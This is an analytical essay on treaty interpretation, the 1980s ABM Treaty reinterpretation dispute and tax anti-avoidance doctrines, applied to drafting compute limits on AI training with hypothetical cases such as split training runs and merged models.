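A state that signs a treaty accepts a text, often after bargaining over single words. Cheng, who did much to develop the opposite argument, acknowledges that a tribunal primarily enforces the intention set out in that text. In a case about Polish warships in the port of Danzig, the Permanent Court refused to read into a treaty stipulations that were said to follow from its drafters' proclaimed intentions. Good faith also protects the party accused of evasion, because it bars the other party from demanding more than they both agreed to.

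Relying on a treaty's purpose is also difficult because a treaty usually has several. Estmark may have joined to keep dangerous models from being built, but also to keep its civilian research going and to avoid falling behind Veria. A tribunal that enforces only the first purpose changes what Estmark agreed to.

The gap may even be part of what the parties agreed. The Soviet Union asked for a ban on transfers in SALT II, and the United States refused. If a court had later read that ban into the general clause, it would have imposed a term that the United States had rejected.

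These are strong arguments against letting purpose override a number. Estmark may go up to the limit of 10²⁵, and it is hard to accuse a state of bad faith for doing so. The arguments are weaker against using purpose to interpret an undefined word. Cheng points out that states have to use words as the other party would reasonably have understood them, and must say so if they want a special meaning. When Estmark consented to a limit on runs, Veria did not agree to Estmark's private idea of what a run is.

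Paulsson (2020), in *An Idealistic but Troublesome Impulse*, objects that nobody can define abuse of rights without open-ended wording that makes decisions unpredictable. Paulsson also notes that Cheng called abuse of rights a theory, not a principle. Paulsson prefers an approach Kiss first described in 1953, in which states treat preventing abuse as a general aim and negotiate specific criteria for each subject. For AI training, those criteria would include a counting rule.

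### When the doctrine has decided a case

In *The Unruly Notion of Abuse of Rights*, Paulsson observes that the International Court of Justice has never decided a case on the basis of abuse of rights. In *US–Shrimp*, the doctrine supported a result that the text already required. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, good faith shaped what the parties had to do after the Court had found breaches on other grounds. *Nicaragua* comes closest to a decision based on a treaty's purpose alone, but the Court also found a breach of the treaty's Article XIX.

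Some older arbitrations went further without using the term "abuse of rights". Lauterpacht cites awards against governments that had an undoubted right to expel foreigners but could not give a good reason for expelling a particular one. In 1843 the King of Prussia held that France owed compensation for closing a stretch of the Senegalese coast to British traders without notice. The Italian jurist Cavaglieri argued that France had simply broken an existing duty to give notice. Sceptics can usually redescribe such cases in this way, which is one reason the dispute over the doctrine has lasted so long.

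The doctrine has succeeded most clearly inside international organisations. Kiss reports that administrative tribunals have repeatedly ruled for employees whose employers used their powers for an improper purpose. Those tribunals have jurisdiction, access to the files and a single employer whose powers they can review. The doctrine would be more effective under an AI treaty that gave an authority similar jurisdiction and access than under one that left the two governments to argue.

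### Judging Estmark's four runs

Veria's best course is to argue about the meaning of "a training run" and use good faith in support. Engineers routinely save a model, stop when a chip fails, and resume from the saved parameters, and they ordinarily call this one run. If every pause began a new run, a laboratory could train a model of any size by pausing often enough, and the limit would bind nobody. Cheng quotes an 1803 arbitration that rejected any reading leaving a party free to choose whether to keep its promise.

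If the laboratory planned the four runs together, Veria should win under Article 31 without having to argue abuse of rights. Small changes to the facts would change this conclusion.

| Change in the facts | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Veria had proposed a limit on each model's total compute, then dropped it in return for inspections. | Estmark probably wins if the runs were separate projects. Even then, a mere pause should not start a new run. |
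| Estmark reaches the same capability in one run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP by using better methods. | Estmark wins. Its conduct may defeat the purpose, but no term of the treaty covers it. |
| Estmark finishes all four runs after signing but before the treaty takes effect. | Under Article 18, the result depends largely on whether the treaty lets Estmark keep the model. |
| Estmark has built the data centre but completed only one run. | Veria has no breach to complain of yet. |

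All this assumes that someone has the authority to decide the dispute. The Court could hear Nicaragua's case because it found that both states had accepted its jurisdiction, through general declarations and a clause in the 1956 treaty. The United States still refused to accept the judgment. In the Danube case, the Court told the parties to negotiate, and Slovakia returned the next year to complain that Hungary would not carry out the ruling. Estmark could finish a fifth run during a week of such talks. If the treaty names no tribunal, or the tribunal can't order a halt while it hears the case, Estmark can act on its own reading of "run" for as long as Veria tolerates it.

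## The reinterpretation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In October 1985 the United States announced a new reading of the ABM Treaty that would permit part of its missile-defence programme. Like Veria, the Soviet Union had no court to turn to. The treaty provided only a Standing Consultative Commission, in which American and Soviet officials could discuss complaints but neither side could outvote the other. Even so, the United States never ran a test that depended on the new reading, mainly because Congress refused to pay for one.

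The two countries had signed the treaty in May 1972 to prevent nationwide defences against long-range missiles. They feared that if one side built such a defence, the other would build more missiles, and that the defended side might be tempted to strike first. In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a defence of this kind. The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), included work on lasers and particle beams that might one day destroy missiles from orbit.

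### The treaty's wording on new technology

Four passages mattered most in the dispute:

- Article II defines an ABM system as one "to counter strategic ballistic missiles or their elements in flight trajectory". It then describes such a system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars.
- Article III bans all deployment except limited numbers of these three components at specified sites on land. Each country could have two sites at first, and one after 1974.
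- Article V forbids each country to "develop, test, or deploy" ABM systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.
- Agreed Statement D, one of several notes attached to the treaty, covers future ABM systems "based on other physical principles". To ensure that both countries observe Article III, it makes limits on such systems a matter for discussion and agreement between them.

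Everyone in the main dispute accepted that neither country could deploy a new kind of defence without the other's agreement. They disagreed about whether Article V also banned developing and testing one.

| Device | Traditional reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Laser at a fixed site on a test range | Testing allowed, deployment banned | Testing allowed, deployment banned |
| Laser in orbit | Testing and deployment banned | Testing allowed, deployment banned |
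| Radar-guided interceptor missile in orbit | Testing and deployment banned | Testing and deployment banned |

### Nitze's warning about Krasnoyarsk

The Heritage Foundation had argued in April 1985, in *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative*, that the treaty's text was ambiguous about new technologies. That autumn Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, reached a similar conclusion after studying the question for about two and a half weeks. He consulted only one of the treaty's American negotiators, Paul Nitze, who was by then a senior adviser on arms control. On 6 October, Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said in a television interview that the treaty "approved and authorized" the testing and development of defences using new physical concepts.

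The next day, in *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State*, Nitze told McFarlane that the legal question was ambiguous. But he saw little to gain from raising it then. The traditional reading allowed everything in the government's five-year, $26 billion plan for SDI, even if Congress funded it in full.

Nitze also saw that the reinterpretation could weaken the American case against a Soviet radar. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, because a large radar farther inland could help to guide a nationwide defence. The Soviet Union was building one deep inside Siberia, near Krasnoyarsk. It said the radar would track objects in space, a purpose that Agreed Statement F permits without qualification. The American charge of a violation depended on reading Statement F in the light of the whole treaty,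 while the Soviet Union relied on reading it alone. The United States would have trouble objecting to that approach if it read Statement D the same way to permit its own lasers.

In a secret directive of 11 October, *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (White House, 1985), Reagan said he considered the broader reading "fully justified" but called the issue moot, because SDI would stay within the restrictive reading. The directive left him free to reconsider once the research had advanced.

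### The text

Sofaer's main argument was that Statement D would be redundant if the articles already covered new technology. He read Article II as defining an ABM system by its purpose and by the components that existed in 1972, so he concluded that Article V did not cover a laser. Statement D refers to systems "created in the future", and both governments accepted that creating something could include developing and testing it. In *Weighing the Evidence*, a Heritage Foundation paper, Holmes and Weinrod (1987) added that the drafters had explicitly banned testing elsewhere and could easily have done so in Statement D.

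Abram Chayes, who had held Sofaer's post under President Kennedy, and Antonia Chayes, a former Air Force official, defended the traditional reading. They argued that Article II defines a system by its function, so Article V applies to anything that performs that function. They called the new reading a "caper" in an article that went into the Congressional Record in March 1987, according to GovInfo's *Chayes, Abram and Antonia*.

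The traditional reading fits the words better. "Currently" would have no purpose in Article II if the list of components were complete. Statement D calls future devices "ABM systems" and "components", the same terms that Article V uses. Statement D also has a use under the traditional reading, because Article V doesn't cover fixed lasers on land. A country could lawfully create such a laser, and Statement D made clear that it could not deploy it without agreement. *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative* (Harbour, 1989) cites Raymond Garthoff, another of the negotiators, who replied to the objection about redundancy that the treaty had other redundancies, and so did Sofaer's version of it.

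### The negotiating record

Sofaer's case was stronger on the negotiating record, most of which was still secret in 1985. In August 1971 President Nixon told the American delegation to seek a ban on developing, testing and deploying all mobile systems, whatever their technology. The delegation proposed that the treaty cover "other devices" that could do the work of missiles, launchers and radars. The Soviet negotiators resisted limits on systems that nobody could describe, and the final articles do not mention "other devices".

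But on 15 September 1971 the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov had justified removing those words by saying that the phrase "ABM systems or components" made them unnecessary, and had agreed that it covered "any type of present or future components". In December Garthoff proposed adding "currently" to Article II, explaining that there could be future systems. The Soviet delegation accepted the change the next day, though one member said it had caused "a very delicate situation" among them.

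Sofaer and Nitze answered that "future components" might mean better radars and rockets, not lasers. Nitze told John Rhinelander, the delegation's former lawyer, that he had found nothing that clearly showed the Soviets had agreed to keep new technologies at fixed sites. The *Memorandum of Conversation* from the State Department's Office of the Historian records the exchange, in which Rhinelander was relying on fifteen-year-old memories.

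The record contains ambiguities, some deliberate, because each delegation wanted to learn about the other's laser research without revealing its own. But most of the Soviet objections concerned a separate American proposal to ban the deployment of new systems even at fixed sites. Sofaer himself conceded in 1987 that both sides had understood Articles I, II and III to bar the deployment of all devices based on new principles. If "ABM systems" includes lasers in those articles, it is hard to see why the same words would exclude them in Article V.

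### Later practice

Neither country had tested a missile-killing laser in space by 1985. Harbour recognises that this is weak evidence of what they thought the treaty allowed, because neither had the technology.

Their statements are better evidence. From 1979 the president's annual reports to Congress on arms control applied the ban to all space-based systems, and the 1984 report explicitly included directed-energy weapons such as lasers. In an interview in April 1983, the Soviet general Nikolai Chervov cited Article V as a ban on defences using lasers and other beams. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, made the same argument in *Pravda* in June 1985, four months before McFarlane's interview.

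These Soviet statements also weaken an argument from fairness. In a March 1987 memorandum, Nitze noted the long-standing view that the United States should not be bound by an interpretation of a treaty that the Soviet Union didn't consider binding on itself. That would have been a good reason to reject the traditional reading if Moscow had claimed a right to test lasers in orbit, but it had publicly said that the treaty forbade such tests.

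### What the Senate heard

*The Proposal for Reinterpreting the ABM Agreement* (De Tar, 1988) notes that the Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2. During the hearings, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird said in a written answer about lasers that the treaty banned developing and testing space-based systems but did not restrict developing lasers for fixed sites on land. James Buckley, one of the two senators who voted against the treaty, opposed it partly because it would prohibit testing a laser in space.

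Holmes and Weinrod pointed to a letter in which Secretary of State William Rogers told Congress that the treaty would not permit the "deployment" of new kinds of systems but did not mention tests. The letter is consistent with both readings, since both ban deployment.

Sofaer first argued that the Senate record supported the broad reading. When senators showed that his study had left out or misrepresented important statements, he withdrew the claim and blamed young lawyers on his staff. In May 1987 Reagan sent Congress a new study by Sofaer, about 300 pages long. It still favoured the broad reading but concluded that the Nixon administration had misled the Senate about the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*.

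Sofaer had a point under international law, because what one government tells its own legislature does not by itself bind the other government. But if a president could disregard what the Senate had been told, senators would not know what they were approving in any treaty. Senator Sam Nunn, the chairman of the Armed Services Committee, warned that they would have to write every important explanation into their resolution of consent, and that so many additions would cause treaties to fail.

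Nunn compared Sofaer's claims with the text, the Senate hearings, the later practice and the negotiating record, and concluded that all four supported the traditional reading. I think he was right, though the negotiating record is less clear than the other three.

### A test that neither reading clearly allowed

The Pentagon's immediate interest was in a rocket interceptor rather than a laser. It wanted to add the interceptor to Delta 181, a planned space experiment, and fire it at a target launched from the ground. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger complained in early 1987 that the experiment had been "redesigned to miss", according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*.

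Nitze doubted that even the broad reading would allow the space-based interceptor. Interceptor missiles are on Article II's list, so Article V bans them from space under either reading. The Pentagon argued that this interceptor used "other physical principles" because it found its target by infrared and ultraviolet light instead of radar. But the United States had been developing an infrared-guided interceptor in 1972, and nobody had claimed then that its guidance exempted it. Even if the new interceptor didn't count as an ABM interceptor, Article VI would still forbid testing it as one.

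Some officials then suggested that one new component could exempt every other component in its system. Nitze asked how U.S. officials would respond if the Soviet Union put new guidance on Galosh, the interceptor that defended Moscow, and claimed that the treaty's main limits no longer applied to it. He thought common sense suggested that the claim would fail.

Near the end of 1987, two years after McFarlane's interview, the administration still did not know whether its new reading allowed it to test such rockets in space, the test it most wanted. In *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Weinberger to the President’s Assistant*, Weinberger was still asking for a legal opinion. He acknowledged that if the rockets did not count as "other physical principles", both readings would prohibit the test.

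The traditional reading had a weakness too, because the treaty did not specify when a new device became a "component". The Pentagon was developing an airborne infrared telescope to track warheads. It called the telescope an "adjunct", a device that assists a radar without replacing it, and kept the telescope's planned performance below the level needed for missile defence. Rhinelander thought the telescope came closer to being a component than any other project at the time. He and Nitze disagreed about the broad reading but agreed that the meaning of "component" mattered more.

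The Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov suggested to Nitze that the two governments set a measurable limit for each new technology, such as a maximum brightness for lasers, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* on their meeting. They could freely test devices below the limit, and the treaty would apply to those above it. The treaty already used a limit of this kind to separate large radars from small ones. Roald Sagdeev, the head of the Soviet space research programme, proposed updating the treaty's list of components instead, so that "radars" would become sensors of every kind and "interceptors" would include beam weapons. An American physicist passed that idea to Nitze, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The governments adopted neither proposal.

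### Why the traditional reading survived

Nunn warned Reagan in early 1987 that acting on the broad reading would cause a constitutional confrontation. Later that year Congress refused to fund tests that went beyond the traditional reading, and it renewed the restriction in the following years. Harbour reports that the administration kept any explicit reference to the treaty out of the restriction, but that the practical effect was the same.

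In May 1988 the Senate approved the INF Treaty on the condition that the United States would interpret it according to the understanding the president and the Senate shared at the time. No president could adopt a different interpretation without the Senate's consent. Reagan objected that a Senate resolution could not change the powers the Constitution gave him, but the Senate repeated the condition for later arms treaties. The condition protects a treaty only against reinterpretation by an American president, and only where the Senate received a clear explanation of the treaty.

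Moscow used a different kind of leverage, refusing for nearly four years to conclude a treaty cutting long-range nuclear weapons unless Washington returned to the traditional reading. It dropped that demand in September 1989 but said it might leave the new treaty if the United States broke the ABM Treaty. The next month the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the Krasnoyarsk radar violated the ABM Treaty, and the Soviet Union later dismantled the radar. By staying within the traditional reading, the United States had at least kept its accusation about the radar credible, though Soviet politics had also changed greatly by then.

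In 1993 the Clinton administration formally returned to the traditional reading. By then it faced the new problem of distinguishing the strategic defences that the treaty limited from theatre defences, which protect troops or a region against shorter-range missiles. Article VI forbade giving missiles other than ABM interceptors the ability to stop strategic missiles, but did not define that ability.

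In September 1997 the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed two agreed statements to settle this, one for slower theatre interceptors and one for faster ones, as the Acronym Institute reported. Both allowed tests only against targets that flew no faster than 5 km per second and no farther than 3,500 km. An interceptor with a speed of up to 3 km per second complied if its tests stayed within those limits. Each government had to judge for itself whether a faster interceptor complied with the treaty. The statement on faster interceptors also banned space-based theatre interceptors and any space-based device that could replace them using other physical principles.

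That last provision avoided the gap that Sofaer had found in the 1972 wording. The speed and range limits were easier to get around, because they restricted only the targets used to test a defence and not the targets it could hit. Clinton never sent the agreements to the Senate, and they did not take effect.

In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice that the treaty required for withdrawal, and the treaty ended in June 2002. Whether he needed to withdraw so soon was disputed. The Carnegie Endowment (2001) had argued that October that a ship's radar included in some of the planned tests was irrelevant to the national defence then under development. But Bush used the treaty's exit clause instead of claiming that the treaty had always allowed what he wanted to do. Opponents of the treaty also recognised how well the traditional reading had held until then. Heritage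 Foundation's *The 10th Anniversary of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Withdrawal* complains that the United States had obeyed the treaty "at the expense of building effective defenses".

### Drafting for the next technology

An AI treaty will face the "currently" problem sooner than the ABM Treaty did. If it defines training as adjusting a model's parameters, a laboratory might give a model lasting new abilities by adding to an external memory without changing the parameters. To cover this, the treaty could define training as "any process that gives a model lasting new abilities, including but not limited to adjusting its parameters, whether or not anyone used that process when this treaty was signed". It would also need a measurable test of when an ability counts as new, or the parties would argue about the meaning of "abilities", as the superpowers did about "components".

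Any agreed statement should name the article it supplements and say that it permits nothing the articles forbid. Such wording in Statement D would have removed most of the argument Sofaer based on it. Drafters should delete any agreed statement that adds nothing, because a later lawyer will look for a reason it is there.

The negotiating record is harder to deal with. The American record was not an agreed document, and the administration at first refused to show it to senators, so for a time the officials who relied on it were almost the only people who could check it. Publishing every exchange would make negotiators more guarded, and Harbour warns that agencies would also fight over smaller points once each remark might have legal weight. A better solution is a short commentary with worked examples, which all parties approve and publish with the treaty. In 1972, a useful example would have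 been whether a party may test a laser in orbit. A government with a secret programme may refuse to answer, but its refusal would at least warn the others before they sign.

The treaty should also say what happens when a party changes its interpretation. It could require the party to notify a joint commission and keep to its previous practice until the other parties agree. This gives every other party a veto, which could preserve a bad interpretation for years. But a party that can't persuade the others can still propose an amendment or withdraw, both of which are public. National legislatures can add protection by copying the Senate's condition and, as Congress did, refusing to fund work that depends on a new interpretation.

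## Anti-avoidance rules in tax law

Tax officials deal with disputed readings of rules every year, whereas few governments ever have to decide whether a rival is misreading a treaty. Tax disputes are common because a gap in a tax code is worth money to whoever finds it, and an adviser can sell the same scheme to hundreds of clients. The Senate Finance Committee's *Economic Substance Doctrine* explains that detailed American tax rules let people work out what they owe with reasonable accuracy. But courts have developed doctrines that deny tax benefits to some transactions that satisfy the literal rules.

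Lawyers call this putting substance over form. A general anti-avoidance rule writes the principle into statute by letting an authority disregard the legal form of an arrangement made to escape an obligation. Such a rule could help an AI regulator deal with schemes that nobody foresaw, but people would argue about when to use it, as they have in tax law for ninety years.

### Gregory v. Helvering

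Evelyn Gregory owned all of United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell those shares and keep the money. If United Mortgage had given her the shares directly, the law would have treated them as a dividend and she would have owed much more tax.

The tax law of 1928 let shareholders receive shares tax-free in a corporate "reorganization". Its definition included a transfer of assets from one company to another that the same owners controlled. Gregory arranged one in less than a week:

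1. On 18 September 1928 she had a new company, Averill Corporation, set up in Delaware.
2. Three days later United Mortgage transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, which issued all its own shares to her.
3. On 24 September Averill dissolved and gave her the Monitor shares.
4. She immediately sold them for $133,333.33.

Gregory deducted a cost of $57,325.45 and reported a capital gain of $76,007.88. The tax commissioner ignored Averill and taxed her as if she had received the whole sale price as a dividend. The Board of Tax Appeals ruled for Gregory, but an appeals court reversed the decision.

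In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted much of Gregory's argument but ruled against her. The justices agreed that people may reduce their taxes by any means the law permits, and that her motive would not have mattered if a real reorganization had taken place. They then considered whether her transaction, apart from the tax motive, "was the thing which the statute intended". They read the statute as referring to the reorganization of a business. Averill, the company she used, was valid, but it had done no business and was never meant to do any. It had only transferred shares to her, so the Court found that there had been no reorganization.

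Judges still disagree about how far this reasoning goes. On a narrow view, the Court interpreted the word "reorganization", much as a tribunal might interpret "training run" in the treaty between Estmark and Veria. On a broader view, courts may refuse a benefit even when a transaction satisfies every word of the law. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP contains few words for a court to interpret, so a drafter who wants courts to take the broader view should write it into the statute.

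### The American economic substance test

Congress did that for federal tax in 2010. Preng, Webber and Vasquez (2026), in *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention*, set out the two conditions that a transaction must meet:

- It changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way, apart from federal income tax.
- The taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it, apart from federal income tax.

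A transaction that fails either condition lacks economic substance, and the taxpayer loses the tax benefit. The taxpayer also owes a penalty, generally even if they acted in good faith. The penalty is 20% of the underpaid tax, or 40% if the transaction wasn't adequately disclosed. The disclosure has to come with the tax return, according to Tax Controversy 360's *Tax Court confirms codified economic substance doctrine requires threshold relevancy determination* (2025), so a taxpayer can't avoid the higher penalty by disclosing the transaction only after an auditor notices it.

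But the test applies only where the doctrine is "relevant", a word that has caused most of the recent trouble, and courts have to decide relevance as if Congress had never passed the statute.

Liberty Global, a telecommunications company, found a gap in the 2017 tax law. Over four days in December 2018, it carried out a four-step plan called Project Soy. The first three steps created $4.8 billion of earnings on paper in a Belgian company it controlled. In the fourth, an affiliate sold its stake in that company to the group's British parent. The paper earnings allowed Liberty Global to treat a $2.4 billion gain as a dividend and deduct all of it.

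The Treasury had tried to close the gap with a retroactive regulation, but a district court held it invalid because the Treasury had not invited public comment first. The government then relied on the economic substance test. Liberty Global admitted that the first three steps met neither of the test's conditions. It argued that the test was irrelevant because it had complied with the tax code and used ordinary steps such as forming a company.

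In the Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026), the majority rejected both arguments. It treated the four steps as one transaction, because otherwise advisers could protect any scheme by including an ordinary step. The same rule is sound for AI, where a scheme could include ordinary steps such as saving a model, setting up an affiliate or buying data.

The dissenting judge, Allison Eid, would have applied the doctrine only when the parties disputed whether the taxpayer had done in substance what a provision requires. Davis Polk's *Divided 10th Circuit affirms District Court economic substance doctrine* explains that some tax provisions depend on form by design, such as those that let a business choose how the tax code classifies it, so it makes little sense to look for substance behind that choice.

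In August 2026 the Tenth Circuit declined to rehear the case. Eid and two colleagues dissented, arguing that the majority's test of whether Congress intended the benefit gives taxpayers too little clarity. In November 2025 the Tax Court had unanimously treated relevance as a separate question in *Patel v. Commissioner*, but upheld the 40% penalty against people who had paid premiums to purported insurance companies. A company's chance of avoiding the test may now depend on where it can appeal.

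### When an affiliate is real

The government lost a case about affiliates, *Perrigo Company and Subsidiaries v. United States of America* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan. Perrigo, a maker of generic medicines, had a contract to sell an Israeli company's heartburn drug in the United States. In November 2006 it assigned the contract to its own Israeli affiliate for $877,832. Over the four tax years in dispute, the drug earned $297.5 million before tax, according to EY's *District court finds pharmaceutical company entitled to refund of taxes* (2025).

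The tax authorities argued that Perrigo had transferred a contract that was sure to succeed to a foreign affiliate, and that the transfer existed only on paper. The judge found that when Perrigo assigned the contract, regulators had not approved the drug, a patent dispute was possible, and the company was building an international business anyway. A tax motive did not change those facts, so the court respected the arrangement. But the judge also thought that the affiliate had paid far too little, and corrected the price using a method that valued the contract at roughly $37 million before some adjustments.

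A court approved a refund of $89.2 million in January 2026, according to EY's *District court judge approves final judgment in case on economic substance doctrine* (2026). The case has since been appealed. The court's approach would be useful to an AI regulator, who could likewise accept that two affiliates have separate businesses and still correct the compute total.

### Britain's double reasonableness test

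Britain chose a narrower rule in the *Finance Act 2013*. Its tax authority, HMRC, must first show that it is reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was the main purpose of an arrangement, or one of the main purposes. HMRC must then show that the arrangement is abusive, meaning that entering into it or carrying it out "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". A tribunal considers all the circumstances, including:

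- whether the results fit the principles and policy behind the tax rules
- whether the arrangement includes contrived or abnormal steps
- whether the taxpayer meant to exploit a shortcoming in the rules

Lawyers call this double reasonableness. Chris Davidson, then head of HMRC's anti-avoidance group, explained in Tax Journal's *Draft GAAR double reasonableness test* (2012) that the test is whether an arrangement can be regarded as reasonable, not whether it is reasonable. A judge who thinks a scheme unreasonable must still allow it if someone could sensibly take the opposite view.

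If HMRC wins, it makes "just and reasonable" adjustments to remove the advantage. A taxpayer who filed a return claiming the advantage can also owe a penalty of 60% of its value. Evidence that HMRC had accepted an established practice counts in the taxpayer's favour.

HMRC generally cannot use the rule until it has referred the arrangement, or an equivalent one, to an independent advisory panel. According to Tax Adviser, a tribunal must take the panel's opinion into account but need not follow it. Critics initially worried that the panel would be too lenient. Tax Research UK's *The new general anti-abuse rule panel is all from the tax profession* (2013) argued that each member would in effect have a veto, because HMRC would hardly ever proceed if even one member thought a scheme reasonable.

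The panel has not reliably protected tax schemes. For instance, it concluded that a scheme for paying people through "dual payments" was not a reasonable course of action (HMRC, *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 29 July 2026*, 2026). The concern about where panel members come from still matters for AI, because many people who understand large training runs work for the companies a panel would have to judge.

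### The EU and tax-treaty tests

Article 6 of a 2016 EU directive requires member states to ignore certain arrangements when they calculate corporate tax. It applies if an arrangement is not genuine and one of the company's main purposes in setting it up was to gain a tax advantage that defeats the object or purpose of the law. An arrangement is non-genuine "to the extent" that the company did not set it up for "valid commercial reasons which reflect economic reality". The phrase "to the extent" lets an authority disregard one part of an arrangement and respect the rest.

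The EU's Court of Justice considered a similarly worded rule on dividends in *Nordcurrent*, decided in April 2025. Lithuania had refused to exempt dividends that a company received from its British subsidiary. The Court held that officials must consider all the circumstances, not just the subsidiary's condition when it paid the dividends. It also held that they must prove both that the subsidiary was not genuine and that there was an improper tax advantage, and that they cannot infer the second from the first alone.

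Companies exploit tax treaties, which reduce double taxation, by routing payments through a country with a favourable treaty. A multilateral convention that took effect in 2018 added a principal purpose test to many of these treaties. Under this test, a country can refuse a treaty benefit if it is reasonable to conclude that getting the benefit was "one of the principal purposes" of an arrangement. The company keeps the benefit only if it is shown that granting it would fit the object and purpose of the treaty's provisions.

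In practice, that last condition usually means the company has to justify itself once officials have shown a suspicious purpose. This makes the principal purpose test considerably easier for an authority to use than the British rule, which requires HMRC to prove both the purpose and the abuse.

### Whether the rules change behaviour

The deterrent effect of a general rule is hard to measure. A country usually applies the rule to everyone at once, leaving no similar group of taxpayers for comparison, and nobody records the schemes that advisers decided not to sell.

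There is better evidence on enforcement. In a 2012 study, Jeffrey Hoopes, Devan Mescall and Jeffrey Pittman compared American public companies' tax payments with their likelihood of being audited. They estimated that raising the probability of an audit from 19% to 37% increased the share of profits that companies paid in tax by nearly two percentage points, a rise of about 7%. The study measured the effect of audits rather than of an anti-avoidance rule, but such a rule probably deters little if officials seldom invoke it.

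American experience fits that. Preng and colleagues describe the tax authority as restrained in using the economic substance test until 2022. Liberty Global designed Project Soy in 2018, eight years after Congress had put the test into statute. The company went through sixteen versions of the plan and watched closely for new regulations. It evidently thought a specific regulation was a greater threat than the general economic substance test, but it lost under the general test.

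Tax authorities can lose a case by acting too late, even when the anti-avoidance rule applies. In a 2026 British case under a narrower anti-avoidance law, a tribunal agreed with HMRC about the scheme but found that HMRC had issued its assessments too late, according to Ross Martin's *HMRC lose anti-avoidance case due to assessments being out of time*.

### Two affiliates and one merged model

Suppose Northgate's country bans training any model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP but has no rule about merging. Two Northgate affiliates each train a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on data that a joint team has divided between them. They then merge the models, which takes almost no further computation. The merged model draws on 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training, 20% more than the limit. The affiliates say they were building separate product lines, one for banks and one for hospitals.

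A regulator should first check whether each product had customers. If hospitals bought the hospital model and used it for a year, the product line was real. How the data was divided matters nearly as much. A hospital model needs medical records and journals, so the claim that the affiliate was building one looks weak if the joint team gave it half of a general dataset, chosen to avoid overlap with the other half. The regulator should also find out when the companies' documents first mention the merger, and whether either affiliate accepted a worse design for its own product to make the models easier to merge.

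The table applies each test as if the forbidden advantage were escaping the compute limit instead of a tax.

| Test | No customers, and a merger within days | Real sales, but a merger planned from the start | Independent products, and a merger first proposed two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | Northgate loses. Dividing the work achieved nothing except a lower count. | Northgate probably wins, because the sales supply both an economic effect and a purpose. | Northgate wins. |
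| British | Northgate loses. | Uncertain. The result defeats the limit, but selling two products is not contrived. | Northgate wins. |
| EU | Northgate loses. | Northgate probably loses on the merger but keeps its two products. | Northgate wins. |
| Principal purpose | Northgate loses. | Northgate probably loses, because escaping the limit was one principal purpose. | Northgate wins. |

The tests give different results in the middle column because they treat mixed motives differently. Under the American test, a substantial business purpose is enough even if the developer cared more about avoiding the limit, and *Perrigo* would help the affiliates. A government could cite *Liberty Global* and ask the court to judge the plan as a whole, but this plan would include real sales, unlike the first three steps of Project Soy.

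Under the principal purpose test, genuine sales are not enough for the merger to pass. Northgate would have to show that allowing a model above the limit fits the purpose of a law against such models. It might be able to show this if the legislature had stated no purpose, or had meant only to slow the growth of single large projects.

The merged model in the right-hand column is more worrying because it is just as capable, and perhaps just as dangerous, yet nobody arranged anything to escape the limit. A test that depends on purpose therefore cannot cover it. A counting rule that adds up all the training behind a model would cover it, and would also settle the other two cases without an argument over motive. An anti-avoidance rule should therefore supplement a counting rule, not replace it.

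Work on AI has so far focused on specific rules, such as the compute adjustments that Pistillo and Villalobos propose and the ban in MIRI's draft treaty on breaking up chip clusters.

### Punishing people under a broad rule

A developer needs to know what is illegal before starting a training run that may cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance (2026), an American advocacy group, makes the same point about tax in a brief in *Harty v. Commissioner*. It argues that courts must define clearly when the economic substance doctrine is relevant, so that taxpayers have fair notice and courts don't take over the legislature's work. In that case, the government is seeking the 40% penalty over a form of instalment sale that the tax code treats as the default. This objection to unclear rules is strong when the penalty is automatic and judges disagree about the test.

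A legislature can answer much of it by separating correction from punishment. It could use a test close to the principal purpose test to decide whether to add two models' compute together, and fine only arrangements that fail the stricter British test. A developer that disclosed its full plan before training could face correction but no fine. This borrows the American idea of a lower penalty for disclosure, but requires disclosure before the training run starts rather than when a tax return is filed.

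However, if the corrected total puts a model over the limit, the developer may have to delete it or surrender it to supervised storage, and that loss could be greater than any fine. An advance ruling would avoid the loss, but a developer with a secret method may not want to describe it to officials, and a developer that intends to evade the rule will not apply for one.

Time is a bigger difference between tax and AI. A tax authority can recover money with interest years later. The courts took until 2026 to reject a scheme that Liberty Global carried out in 2018. An AI regulator could not wait that long. It would need the power to freeze the merged model during the dispute, and to compensate the developer if it turned out to be wrong.

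### Applying the rule to governments

A company leaves evidence of its purpose. Liberty Global's advisers wrote plans, its managers gave sworn testimony, and the company made admissions that nearly decided the case. But a defence ministry can classify equivalent papers, and its officials may have supported a project for different reasons, so an international tribunal would often fail to find one purpose for the whole government.

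*Gregory* suggests a way around this problem, because the justices set the tax motive aside and looked at what Averill had done. A treaty could likewise require its members to justify divided training by its design and results, as the International Court of Justice required of Japan for its whaling programme. A technical panel could apply the British standard and condemn only arrangements that no independent specialist could reasonably defend. Rival governments might accept that standard more readily than a search for improper motives.

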